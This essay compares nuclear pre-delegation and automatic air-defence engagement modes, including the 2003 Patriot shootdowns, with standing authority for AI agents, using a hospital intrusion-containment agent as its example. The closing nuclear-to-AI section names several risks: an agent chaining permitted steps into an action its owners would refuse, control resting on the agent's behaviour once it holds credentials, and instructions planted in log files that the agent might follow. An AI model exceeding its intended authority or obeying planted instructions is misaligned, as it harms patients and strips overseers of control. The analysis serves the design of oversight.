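# Standing authority for AI agents and human authorization under machine-speed pressure

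## Speed, permission and the always/never problem

Standing authority is permission granted in advance that lets a system take a class of actions without asking each time. Under per-action authorization, a person must approve each action first. Navies have had to choose between the two for decades, because a missile can cross the last few kilometres to a ship faster than an officer can weigh a request to fire. Network defenders face a similar choice, because malicious software can spread through an organization while the only administrator who could approve a shutdown is asleep. Waiting for approval can make a system act too late, but standing authority can let it act wrongly before anyone has reviewed the case.

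### Always and never

Nuclear planners gave this problem its sharpest form. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter on the safety and control of the US stockpile, requires that a weapon always go off on its target when the President orders it and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver and the cyber specialist Kenneth Geers call this the always-never dilemma. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, they explain that many measures that help meet one half of the requirement create risks for the other. Specialists use "positive control" for measures that ensure an authorized action happens and "negative control" for measures that prevent an unauthorized or accidental one.

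A simple case shows how the two collide. Suppose a commander can fire only after a code arrives from the capital. The code serves "never", since a rogue or panicked officer cannot launch without it. But an enemy who destroys the capital, or merely cuts the line, has then disarmed the commander too. To close that gap the government hands over the code in advance. The weapons will now work after a surprise attack, which is what "always" demands. The commander, however, now holds everything that a genuine launch order contains and so, as Feaver and Geers point out, can make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down the chain. The lock is still on the weapon, but the protection against misuse has become the commander's integrity. (Presidents have in fact granted authority of this kind to senior officers, a practice known as pre-delegation.)

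Safety measures can also prevent a weapon from working when it is needed. US warheads contain a weaklink, a component that must work for the weapon to detonate and that engineers design to fail early in a fire or crash. A warhead in a burning aircraft therefore becomes safe but unusable. The political scientist Narang, in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019), describes the general choice as one between a force that fails safe when orders stop coming and a force that fails deadly because the people holding the weapons can still use them.

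Engineers have come very close to guaranteeing some parts of "never." The Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident. Those limits apply before the weapon receives its enabling signals. They do not cover the risk that matters most for standing authority, which is that somebody sends the signals in error. One of the warhead's locks opens only on a signal of human intent, which designers do not allow the weapon to store, so a person has to enter it. This per-action authorization, built into the hardware, protects well against lightning but hardly at all against a person who has the signal and is mistaken about what is happening.

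False beliefs of that kind have nearly had consequences. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes how a wrongly installed training tape led to a night-time warning of 200 Soviet missiles, and how the failure of a 46-cent chip led to another of 220. It also cautions that training crews to expect surprise attack could bias release procedures towards "always". That would shift the balance without any change to locks or codes.

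Feaver and Geers themselves hold that cyberattacks do not pose the always/never dilemma in its nuclear form, because they do not threaten a society's existence. That seems right about the stakes, but network defense still involves a similar trade-off. A defense that fails to disconnect an infected machine lets the infection spread, and one that disconnects a healthy machine stops somebody's work. The lower stakes weaken the case for absolute rules but do not settle which mistake to prefer in a given network.

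### Who decided, and when

Discussions of military AI usually sort systems by a person's role in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop approves each action, which is per-action authorization. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems both run on standing authority.

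These phrases are often less precise than they look. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes dropping them. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, and he notes that the directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, not a human in the loop. He objects that people use the loop phrases for two different loops, a tactical one around the single shot and an operational one around the mission.

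His example is a future air-to-air missile that recognizes targets by computer vision and is fired where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander has authorized the use of force, and a pilot launches the missile. The missile then turns on its seeker, searches, selects a target and flies into it, and no one can override it after launch. A human was in the loop in the operational sense, and arguably in the tactical sense up to the launch, but not when the missile selected which aircraft to hit. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the weapon has a human in the loop and both be telling the truth.

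Horowitz's preferred wording also has a weakness, because nearly every weapon that somebody has switched on involves some human judgment. The wording does not specify how long before the shot the person made that judgment, or how much they knew about the target. Horowitz also advocates that the Pentagon field autonomy faster, and looser wording suits that aim. To compare systems, it is more useful to ask who gave permission, for which actions, how long beforehand, and who can still stop them. Standing authority moves the human decision earlier, when the person has longer to think but knows less about the particular case.

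### Where the seconds go

Authorization latency is the time from detecting a threat to having permission to act on it. It has five parts:

- Detection is the time a sensor needs to turn a first faint return into a confirmed track or alert.
- Notification is the time that alert takes to reach a person who may decide.
- Understanding is the time that person needs to work out what the alert means.
- Decision is the time spent choosing between acting and holding back.
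- Transmission is the time the answer takes to reach the weapon or the software that will carry it out.

Per-action authorization works only if these five delays and the response itself all fit into the time before the damage occurs. Standing authority removes every delay except detection from the emergency.

A sea-skimming missile makes the arithmetic concrete. Such a missile flies a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar. A radar at height *h* sees as far as the point where its beam grazes the surface, and by Pythagoras that distance is close to the square root of 2*Rh*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. The missile's own height adds a second stretch of the same form. The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius, a convention that RF Essentials, a technical reference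 site, also follows. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the result is:

distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. One flying at 900 m/s takes about 31 seconds. Raising the radar to 30 m adds about 4 km, or 14 seconds of warning against the slower missile and less than 5 against the faster one. Humid air just above the sea can hide a missile at ranges where the formula predicts detection, or make one detectable further out.

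The table sets two chains of approval against those times. The individual figures are assumptions for illustration.

| Step | Officer on the ship | Distant headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 s | 4 s |
| Notification | 2 s | 20 s |
| Understanding | 7 s | 30 s |
| Decision | 5 s | 20 s |
| Transmission | 2 s | 10 s |
| Total | 20 s | 84 s |
| Left against a 300 m/s missile | 72 s | 8 s |
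| Left against a 900 m/s missile | 11 s | none |

Testimony from the Red Sea suggests that the 20-second total is realistic for a practised crew. The destroyer USS Carney spent almost eight months there in 2023 and 2024, shooting down weapons that the Houthi movement fired from Yemen. Its commander said that for each anti-ship ballistic missile, his crew checked whether it was inbound, whether the ship's weapons could reach it, and whether any sailor was out on deck. *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that he put the whole sequence at nine to 20 seconds. That figure reflects favourable conditions, because the horizon hides ballistic missiles less as they arrive from above, and the crew was expecting attack. CBS News also reported that destroyer crews in the area often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with what weapon.

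So a person on board can approve a shot at the slower missile with time to spare. Approval is barely possible against the faster one. After 20 seconds that missile is less than 10 km away, and an interceptor flying equally fast would meet it about 5 km from the ship, leaving little room for a second try. Approval from a distant headquarters would come 53 seconds after the fast missile had hit. An officer who must approve every engagement in turn, at nine seconds each, has time to approve shots at only three fast missiles, even before allowing for the interceptors' flight.

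A real engagement had a smaller margin than any of these. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. CENTCOM's announcement didn't give the distance, but Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, cites US officials who said the missile came within about a mile, roughly five seconds' flight at 300 m/s, before the ship's last-resort gun destroyed it. Nobody has publicly explained why the longer-range defenses hadn't stopped it. An analyst quoted in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* suggested that it may have been a sea-skimmer, which a ship might not see until it is well inside the range of the ship's larger missiles.

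No equivalent of the horizon formula gives the warning time for a network attack. Feaver and Geers observe that malicious code can cross the world in a fraction of a second, but that an intrusion as a whole usually moves at human speed, through several steps at which a defender may catch it. The time available to respond depends on which step the defender notices.

### Fixed automatic systems and AI agents

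The gun that saved the Gravely was a Phalanx, a computer-controlled, radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980. It can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute. An operator normally controls it directly. Horowitz explains that when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode in which it engages them by itself. In that mode, the Phalanx applies set rules to sensor data and does not form plans of its own.

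An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps with tools. Suppose a hospital uses one to contain intrusions on its network. The agent reads the login records and finds an account active at an odd hour. It checks which machines the account has accessed, then disables the account. Suspicious traffic continues, so the agent infers that the intruder has a second way in and disconnects the server that looks responsible, which may also hold the medication records for a ward.

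The officer who turns on the Phalanx's automatic mode knows that the gun will fire at objects within range that meet its criteria. This can still go badly wrong, for instance if a friendly aircraft meets the criteria, but testers can run the rules against thousands of recorded or simulated tracks. Whoever turns on the hospital's agent knows its goal and tools but can only guess at the sequence of steps it will take. Each step may be within its permissions even if the hospital would have refused the sequence as a whole. This makes standing authority harder to define for an agent, regardless of whether the agent is more accurate than the gun.

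The key difference between these systems is whether they plan. Horowitz's computer-vision missile uses AI to recognize a target, but it has only one thing to do once it finds one, so it is much more like the Phalanx than like the hospital's agent.

### Permission by degrees

Few real systems have to rely on only one kind of permission. Feaver and Geers note that a president can make pre-delegated authority as restrictive or permissive as desired, and the same is true of authority given to machines. The most obvious way to limit that authority is by type of action. Their proposal for military cyber defense allows simple blocking of an attack even when the attacker is unknown, but requires a firm identification before significant retaliation.

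Authority can also be limited by place. Acting inside one's own network is less dangerous than reaching into somebody else's, where the attacking computer may also be running a clinic's systems. Authority can be limited by time as well, as when an operator turns on an automatic mode for one raid and turns it off afterwards. But Feaver and Geers warn that delegated nuclear authority, which should in theory return to the president once communications recover, might not do so cleanly in a fast-moving crisis.

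Reversibility may be the most useful limit for software, because so many of its actions, unlike firing an artillery shell, can be undone. An administrator can unblock a network address in minutes, for example. But an easily reversed action can still have effects that are hard to undo, as when a ward loses access to its medication records for an hour. The hospital could therefore let its agent disconnect any office laptop immediately, for up to an hour, but require it to ask before acting on a server.

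## How nuclear states delegate and withhold authority

Nuclear states have placed limits of this kind on human delegates since the 1950s. The American record is unusually open because researchers have spent decades persuading officials to declassify the orders.

### Who decides, and what the measures favour

Feaver's work on the US arsenal draws two distinctions that writers often confuse. One separates positive control measures, such as a spare radio link to a bomber base, from negative ones, such as a combination lock on the bomb.

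In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux summarizes Feaver's definitions of assertive and delegative command, which concern who makes nuclear decisions. Under assertive command, political leaders keep close administrative control of those decisions and extensive physical control of the weapons. Under delegative command, the officers who look after the weapons have physical possession of them and the autonomy to decide.

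Narang treats the two distinctions as closely linked, so that a state favouring negative control counts as assertive and one favouring positive control as delegative. There is a good reason for the link. Handing weapons over is usually the cheapest way to make sure they still work after the capital has gone. But a state can also pay for reliability without delegating, or delegate and keep the locks on. If one sorts cases by the kind of measure that stands out, all four combinations have examples:

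| | Mainly positive control | Mainly negative control |
|---|---|---|
| Delegative command | A British missile submarine carries all the information needed to launch | A US custodian in a field unit holds the code to a locked weapon |
| Assertive command | China's leaders keep release to themselves and rely on a command system meant to survive a nuclear strike | South Africa kept its weapons in pieces, and assembly required political, military and scientific representatives |

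In 1962, President Kennedy's science adviser described the custodian with the code as an option. The other three examples come from Narang, who relies on open sources about secret systems.

The submarine also shows that a crew can have the ability to fire without the authority. Narang counts it as delegated because the crew are able to fire, whether or not anybody has authorized them to. Conversely, a commander can have permission to fire but lack the code.

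Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, objects that the choice between delegative and assertive command leaves out timing. Someone in the military must eventually fire the weapon, so every nuclear state delegates the ability to do so at some point, and the useful question is when. States with delegative control delegate it in peacetime, keeping weapons assembled with few or no locks. States with assertive control wait until late in a crisis and store the weapons' components separately until then.

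Narang places conditional control between these. Leaders hold authority centrally in peacetime, but as forces mobilize, crews assemble the weapons and remove the locks, and local commanders gain the ability to fire. He puts Russia and North Korea in this group. He suspects Pakistan belongs there too, since its short-range nuclear missiles may have few physical controls left once they leave their garrisons.

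Conditional control is a sensible compromise in ordinary times, but the transition between control arrangements creates risks. An enemy may mistake the assembly of weapons for preparation to attack. Officers gain influence over nuclear decisions just as political leaders are trying to keep military operations in line with policy, and everyone has poor information. Arceneaux considers assertive control the least likely to cause escalation, though it may leave the state unable to retaliate after a first strike.

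Domestic politics, as well as military need, can lead states to delegate. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, compared India with Pakistan and found that the threats they faced explained their command systems poorly, while the army's political weight explained them better. Officers who intervened more in politics obtained procedures that let them respond faster. Feaver had expected the opposite, that confident civilian governments would delegate more. Two countries are a small sample, and Arceneaux's later work gives external threats a larger role. Even so, the comparison is a reason to ask how much of an organization's request for standing authority reflects the threat and how much reflects the organization's own interests.

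### American pre-delegation from Eisenhower to Ford

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower first permitted commanders to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of US territory. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorization for emergencies that left no time to consult him. An early draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), reproduced in the online document collection The President and the Bomb, limited commanders to necessary military targets and to the size and number of weapons needed, and required them to report any use to the President immediately.

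Turning the authorization into instructions took more than two years, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the wording (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). In June 1958 Eisenhower objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the text, and each had to certify that he had shown it to nobody else.

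The finished instructions named the attacks that could trigger the authority, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on large US forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the President or a successor. Each command received separate orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the bomber force, covered cases where approved procedures had authenticated a nuclear attack and the Joint Chiefs were out of contact. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to warn crews sent to retaliate that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets.

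The limits also varied with the likely harm. In 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarized the rules in a memorandum to President Johnson, which the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, later obtained. Senior commanders could attack threatening bombers or submarines in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting anyone. After a Soviet strategic attack on the United States or its forces abroad, they had to make every effort to consult the President, as far as their command's survival allowed. If the attack hit only US forces overseas, they could strike the attackers but could not automatically strike Soviet territory. Eisenhower had also opposed letting commanders pass the authority to subordinates without a President's specific approval.

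These limits were careful for their time, but they left a large gap. Burr notes that the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad. If Warsaw Pact tanks had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany, the instructions would have allowed the American commander in Europe to start a nuclear war.

According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. General Curtis LeMay, who led the bomber force until 1957, came to believe that he had such authority in practice. He told a presidential commission that year that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing. Eisenhower's later instructions allowed a response to an attack, not a first strike of the kind LeMay described.

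The public did not know about this. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, and he did not correct the denial when Bundy advised him to make a statement.

Four years later, Johnson's advisers told him that the orders were unsafe. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record the discussion of 14 October. The existing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack. They also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, the national security adviser. The advisers recommended a more limited response against one country or the other, a conventional response to a conventional attack, and two documents of instructions instead of one. Johnson approved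 the changes the next day.

Oddly, nobody had made these changes earlier. Burr (2012) explains in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the main US war plan had already been revised to let a President spare individual countries, and that NATO had moved away from an automatic nuclear response in 1967. The advance orders had apparently kept the older assumptions. A president deciding during a crisis can take a policy change into account, but an order written in advance stays the same until somebody remembers to rewrite it.

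In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these arrangements. It is not publicly known whether the government revoked them all. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed.

### Why a lock cannot stop the delegate

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, which will not arm until someone enters the right number. President Kennedy ordered such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether US or allied forces were to use them, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached a list of four aims that the locks might serve, each harder to achieve than the one before:

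- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
- preventing unauthorized use by US or allied troops in high tension or combat
- keeping a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner thought that the available equipment would probably stop an individual and would deter the troops. Protection after seizure needed more development. Modern locks also limit the number of attempts to unlock them, though Narang notes that specialists have always expected locks to delay unauthorized use rather than make it impossible.

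A nuclear weapon can be locked whether the authority to use it is held centrally or delegated. Wiesner wrote that any level of headquarters could hold the combination, and that in an emergency the government could release it to the US custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready as if it had no lock.

A commander who must act after losing contact with the capital has to hold the code already, so the lock cannot restrain that commander. Leaving the code with a third office does not solve this. An enemy might destroy that office too, and if it were certain to survive and answer, the President could have given the decision to that office instead of to the commander.

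Feaver and Geers therefore hold that no technical barrier must block a delegate in the scenarios that pre-delegation is meant to cover. A code lock still protects against unauthorized use by a thief or a pilot further down the chain of command. Splitting the code between two officers adds protection against one who is disloyal or unstable, but not against two loyal officers who are both wrong about whether war has begun.

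Even without pre-delegation, locks on nuclear weapons protect less well against unauthorized use once the first weapon has been fired. War on the Rocks argues that US safeguards focus on preventing use before a President has authorized any, and that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, when controlling escalation matters most.

### The nuclear case for and against

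Feaver and Geers add a third demand to "always" and "never": civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. Whether pre-delegation seems to meet this demand depends on whether one considers the law or the likely course of a war.

The main advantage of predelegating nuclear authority is that an enemy cannot disarm the country by killing its leaders or cutting their communications. Predelegation also keeps the legal chain of command intact, since the advance instructions stand in for the order that the President would presumably have given. Feaver and Geers compare it with two alternatives. Presidential succession, which runs through the vice president and congressional leaders to the cabinet, is too slow for a nuclear attack, and few of the successors would be ready to manage a war. Passing military command automatically from the President to the defense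 secretary and then to senior officers would be faster, but it rests on weaker legal ground and could leave several people acting as president as communications fail and recover.

They also call pre-delegation essentially free, because the alternative is building a communications network that can survive every imaginable attack. This is true only of the budget, because pre-delegation also increases risk.

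That risk depends mostly on the commander's integrity, but integrity may not be enough, because honest officers and politicians can want different things. A general about to lose his forces may feel that he must use his weapons before the enemy destroys them, while a president might prefer to accept the loss and keep the war from spreading. The general could follow his instructions faithfully and still do what the president would have forbidden. Civilians would legally remain in control, but Feaver and Geers concede that actual control could pass to the military very quickly.

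Writing better conditions helps only up to a point. Narrow conditions may not cover the attack that comes, while loose ones leave a commander too much room for interpretation with nuclear weapons. Publishing some of the conditions strengthens deterrence, but publishing too many shows an enemy how to defeat them. Feaver and Geers also warn that political leaders and officers can come to understand the rules differently over time, and the 1968 meeting suggests that this was a real danger. Uncertainty about the return of authority to the President also counts against pre-delegation.

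They find the case much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers. A defensive weapon is useful only for a very short time, so a delay is more likely to waste it. An unauthorized shot would also probably do less harm, because it would explode mainly over the United States or Canada. An offensive weapon would explode on enemy soil and greatly increase the pressure to retaliate.

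These air defense weapons would do less harm only in relative terms. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes war plans for the widespread use of thousands of them. Their use also threatened the territory of close allies, which Feaver and Geers count among the most sensitive parts of the policy. The argument from short warning and limited damage is still the part of the nuclear case that applies best elsewhere. It is stronger for a conventional gun that protects one ship, where the warning may be shorter and a mistake would kill far fewer people.

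### What carries over to AI agents

The nuclear vocabulary fits an AI agent reasonably well if one separates what the agent is able to do from what it has permission to do. For the hospital agent that contains intrusions, the correspondence looks like this:

| Nuclear command | Hospital agent |
|---|---|
| Possession of the weapon | Access to a tool that can disconnect machines |
| Code | The credential that makes the network accept the command |
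| Order | The instruction or rule that permits disconnection in this case |
| Integrity of the commander | How reliably the agent's behaviour stays within what the hospital intended |

Negative and positive control also apply to AI agents. Suppose the hospital wants an administrator to approve every server disconnection. It can enforce that with negative control, by giving the agent no server credential. It can add positive control, while still leaving the decision to people, by paying for a second administrator on call and a telephone line that works when the network is down.

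If the hospital delegates instead, it can store credentials on the agent's machine so that they work during an outage. It can also issue credentials that work only on office laptops and expire after an hour. The agent can then act without asking, but only within narrow limits.

Conditional control would mean giving the agent credentials for the servers only once somebody declares an incident. The hospital would carry less risk on ordinary days. Arceneaux's worry about loosening control when information is worst would still apply, but the worry about threatening others largely would not, because the hospital would be disconnecting only its own servers. The rule would also create a new danger, since an intruder who knew it could stage a noisy false incident to get the credentials released.

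The argument about locks may be the most useful part of the comparison. If the hospital instructs its agent to ask before touching a server but leaves a working server credential in the agent's configuration, it has issued an order without a lock, and nothing prevents the agent from acting without approval. Control then depends on the agent's behaviour, as control of nuclear weapons once depended on the integrity of up to seven commanders. Withholding the credential solves this problem, but leaves the agent unable to act when the approver can't be reached. If the approval software runs on the network that the intruder has disabled, the hospital faces Eisenhower's choice between delegating authority in advance and risking that no one can authorize a response.

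The comparison is also weaker because network defense has much lower stakes and involves far more decisions. Feaver and Geers observe that the US military always prepared for nuclear war after Hiroshima and Nagasaki but never fought one, while US networks are almost always under some form of attack. Pre-delegated nuclear authority therefore has almost no operating record, and nobody can say how often a commander would have misused it. An agent soon builds up a record that its owner can study, but it also has many more chances to be wrong. If it makes 200 containment decisions a day and one in 1,000 is mistaken, it makes 73 mistakes a year.

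Eisenhower was also dealing with a handful of people. If one general misunderstood his orders, the other six might still have read theirs correctly. A software company might run thousands of copies of one agent, and all of them would share any flaw in the underlying model. Copies given the same misleading data are likely to make the same mistake at about the same time. Correcting the model once can fix them all, but until then having many copies provides little protection.

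Finally, AI agents lack the restraints that applied to Eisenhower's commanders. He had a senior official meet the commanders to make sure that they agreed on the letter and spirit of the instructions. They also had careers to lose, and a military court could try them. Responsibility for what an agent does has to stay with the people who granted its authority and set the terms. Unlike a general, however, an agent can go through 10,000 simulated intrusions before anyone gives it a credential.

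Deception also works differently against AI agents. Nuclear forces use codes to tell a genuine order from a forged one, and they keep orders separate from intelligence about the enemy. An agent built on a language model may take in both as text. An intruder who writes a false instruction into a log file might therefore get the agent to follow it without stealing a code.

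## Automatic engagement modes in air and missile defense

Eisenhower began pre-delegation with air defense, and armed forces have since built advance authority into the weapons themselves. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the American push for automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and later to the threat of atomic air attack. This authority now takes the form of an engagement mode, a setting that determines which steps of an engagement a weapon system performs without an operator. US policy allows such modes and exempts those that protect ships and bases from an extra senior review.

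### Aegis and the captain's rules

Aegis is the combat system that connects radar and weapons on more than 80 US Navy warships. Its central computer applies rules called doctrine statements, each of which describes a kind of target and how much of the engagement the computer may carry out against it. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which draws on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training centre, describes four settings:

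| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Prepare the shot and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Finish preparing it and fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Take a deliberate step to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that fits the statement | Nothing, though the crew can intervene |

A captain can combine these, for example by using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning.

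Months before a deployment, the ship's senior Aegis staff draft statements for the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. Once in the region, the crew run the statements with the weapons disabled, to check that nothing in the surroundings would trigger a launch. Only the captain may activate a statement, unless written orders give that power to the tactical action officer on watch. Activation takes seconds, and one button can switch on a package of statements to defend against a mass attack.

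Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with no statement active. In his view, manual control works well against one or two missiles. But a watch team of ten or twelve people can miss something when cruise missiles arrive from several directions while the team is also fighting small boats and launching helicopters.

His sailors simulated a shot in each setting. The manual shot took well under a minute, the Semi-Auto shot took less than half as long, and the Auto-Special shot took only a few seconds. A manual shot would therefore be fast enough against the slower of the two sea-skimming missiles described earlier, but might be too slow against the faster one.

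### One track in Auto-Special

People act at more points in an automatic engagement than the name suggests. For a cruise missile, the sequence runs as follows:

1. **Human act:** the staff write a statement that puts fast, low, approaching objects under Auto-Special, and the captain approves it.
2. **Human act:** the crew test the statement in the region with the weapons disabled.
3. **Human act:** the captain expects an attack and activates the statement.
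4. The radar detects an object, and the computer builds a track from successive returns.
5. The computer compares the track with the statement and finds that it fits.
6. **Human act:** the tactical action officer turns a key from red to green, which connects power to the weapons.
7. The computer launches a missile.
8. **Human act, if needed:** the crew order the missile to destroy itself in flight.

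The key in step 6 operates the Fire Inhibit Switch. While the switch is at red, no voltage can reach the weapons, whatever the software does. In the simulation, Galluch's team left the switch at red until the track appeared and returned it to red as soon as the missile had launched.

If the officer waits for a track before turning the key to green, a person still authorizes each launch, and the ship is close to per-action authorization even in its most automatic mode. If the officer leaves the key at green throughout a raid, nobody has to do anything between detection and launch, and the ship is running on standing authority. The Pentagon's rules don't distinguish between these cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a weapon counts as human-supervised if operators can monitor and halt its engagements, which they can do with the key in either position.

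### Patriot and the operator's veto

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' work on the system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is confused or looking elsewhere, Patriot therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile after launch. Crews can choose different modes for different threats, and they have often used automatic mode only for ballistic missiles.

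An engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit and waiting was very dangerous. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. In its first guidance, in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode at all.

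That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to take part in each step. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped. The Army nevertheless had great confidence in automatic mode after the war, although crews had reported near misses with friendly aircraft.

Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few chances for an operator to influence an engagement once it starts. Scharre adds that Patriot operators in 2003 chose from a handful of modes whose rules others had written years earlier, while an Aegis captain approves rules written for that ship and voyage. The advocacy group ARI argues more generally in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, which fits Patriot well but Aegis less well.

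### C-RAM and the last check

C-RAM, short for counter rocket, artillery and mortar, protects bases with a land version of the Phalanx gun. Its radars detect a shell in flight, and its computers predict where it will land, sound an alarm and aim the gun. The Army has published less about crew procedure than the Navy has about Aegis. Public accounts generally describe an operator confirming that the track is a real incoming round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then allowing the gun to fire.

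The operator has time for this check because a mortar shell spends most of its flight out of the gun's range. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees at a target 4 km away stays in the air for √(2 × 4,000 / 9.81), or about 29 seconds. If the gun can hit the shell only within about 1.5 km, it can do so only in roughly the last nine seconds of flight. Even if detection takes five seconds, the operator has about 15 seconds to look for aircraft before the shell comes within range. A rocket launched from a shorter distance might leave the operator almost no time to check.

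The operator can supply information the computer may lack, such as that a helicopter is about to take off, but does nothing to improve the aim.

### Weapons control status

Air defense commanders also issue a separate order, the weapons control status, which says how sure of a target's identity a crew must be before firing. US forces use three:

- **Weapons free** allows a crew to fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.
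- **Weapons tight** allows fire only at targets that the crew has identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold** allows fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

The status sets the identification standard a target must meet, and the engagement mode determines who acts once the target has met it. A commander can combine any status with any mode.

An identification friend or foe (IFF) device answers coded radio queries. If an aircraft whose IFF is broken approaches a battery in automatic mode under weapons tight, the computer labels the aircraft "unknown" and holds fire, because a missing reply doesn't prove that a target is hostile. Under weapons free, the same battery in the same mode would shoot. If the commander keeps weapons tight but switches to semi-automatic mode, the battery won't launch even at a target labeled hostile until an operator approves.

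Now suppose the aircraft descends to land on a path like that of a missile diving on the battery's radar. The computer labels it hostile, which meets the standard for weapons tight, so automatic mode fires. The stricter status doesn't protect the aircraft because the identification is wrong. Weapons hold might not help either, since a crew may still fire in self-defense.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

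In a similar case on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, but here an operator approved the shot.

The battery's equipment was too old to receive other units' radar pictures, so the 22-year-old lieutenant in charge asked those units by radio whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars may not have been in a position to see it. The Tornado's IFF wasn't transmitting, and nobody had loaded the codes the battery needed to read it. With seconds left, the crew fired. A British board of inquiry later criticized the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles as too broad.

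The Army responded by ordering batteries to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. Because commanders wanted a second check before any launch, it also had them keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person made the launchers ready.

On 2 April a battery tracked a false ballistic missile, probably because of interference between Patriot radars, which the Army had strung out along the road to Baghdad instead of spreading them over an area. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so two missiles launched at once. They found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 whose IFF was working, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

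The standby rule was supposed to add a human decision. But it left automatic mode on, so an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire. The director either didn't know this or had forgotten it under pressure.

The accounts differ on blame. Scharre writes that investigators found no one at fault in either shootdown. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missiles, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight. Both accounts may be right if nobody acted on the recommendation.

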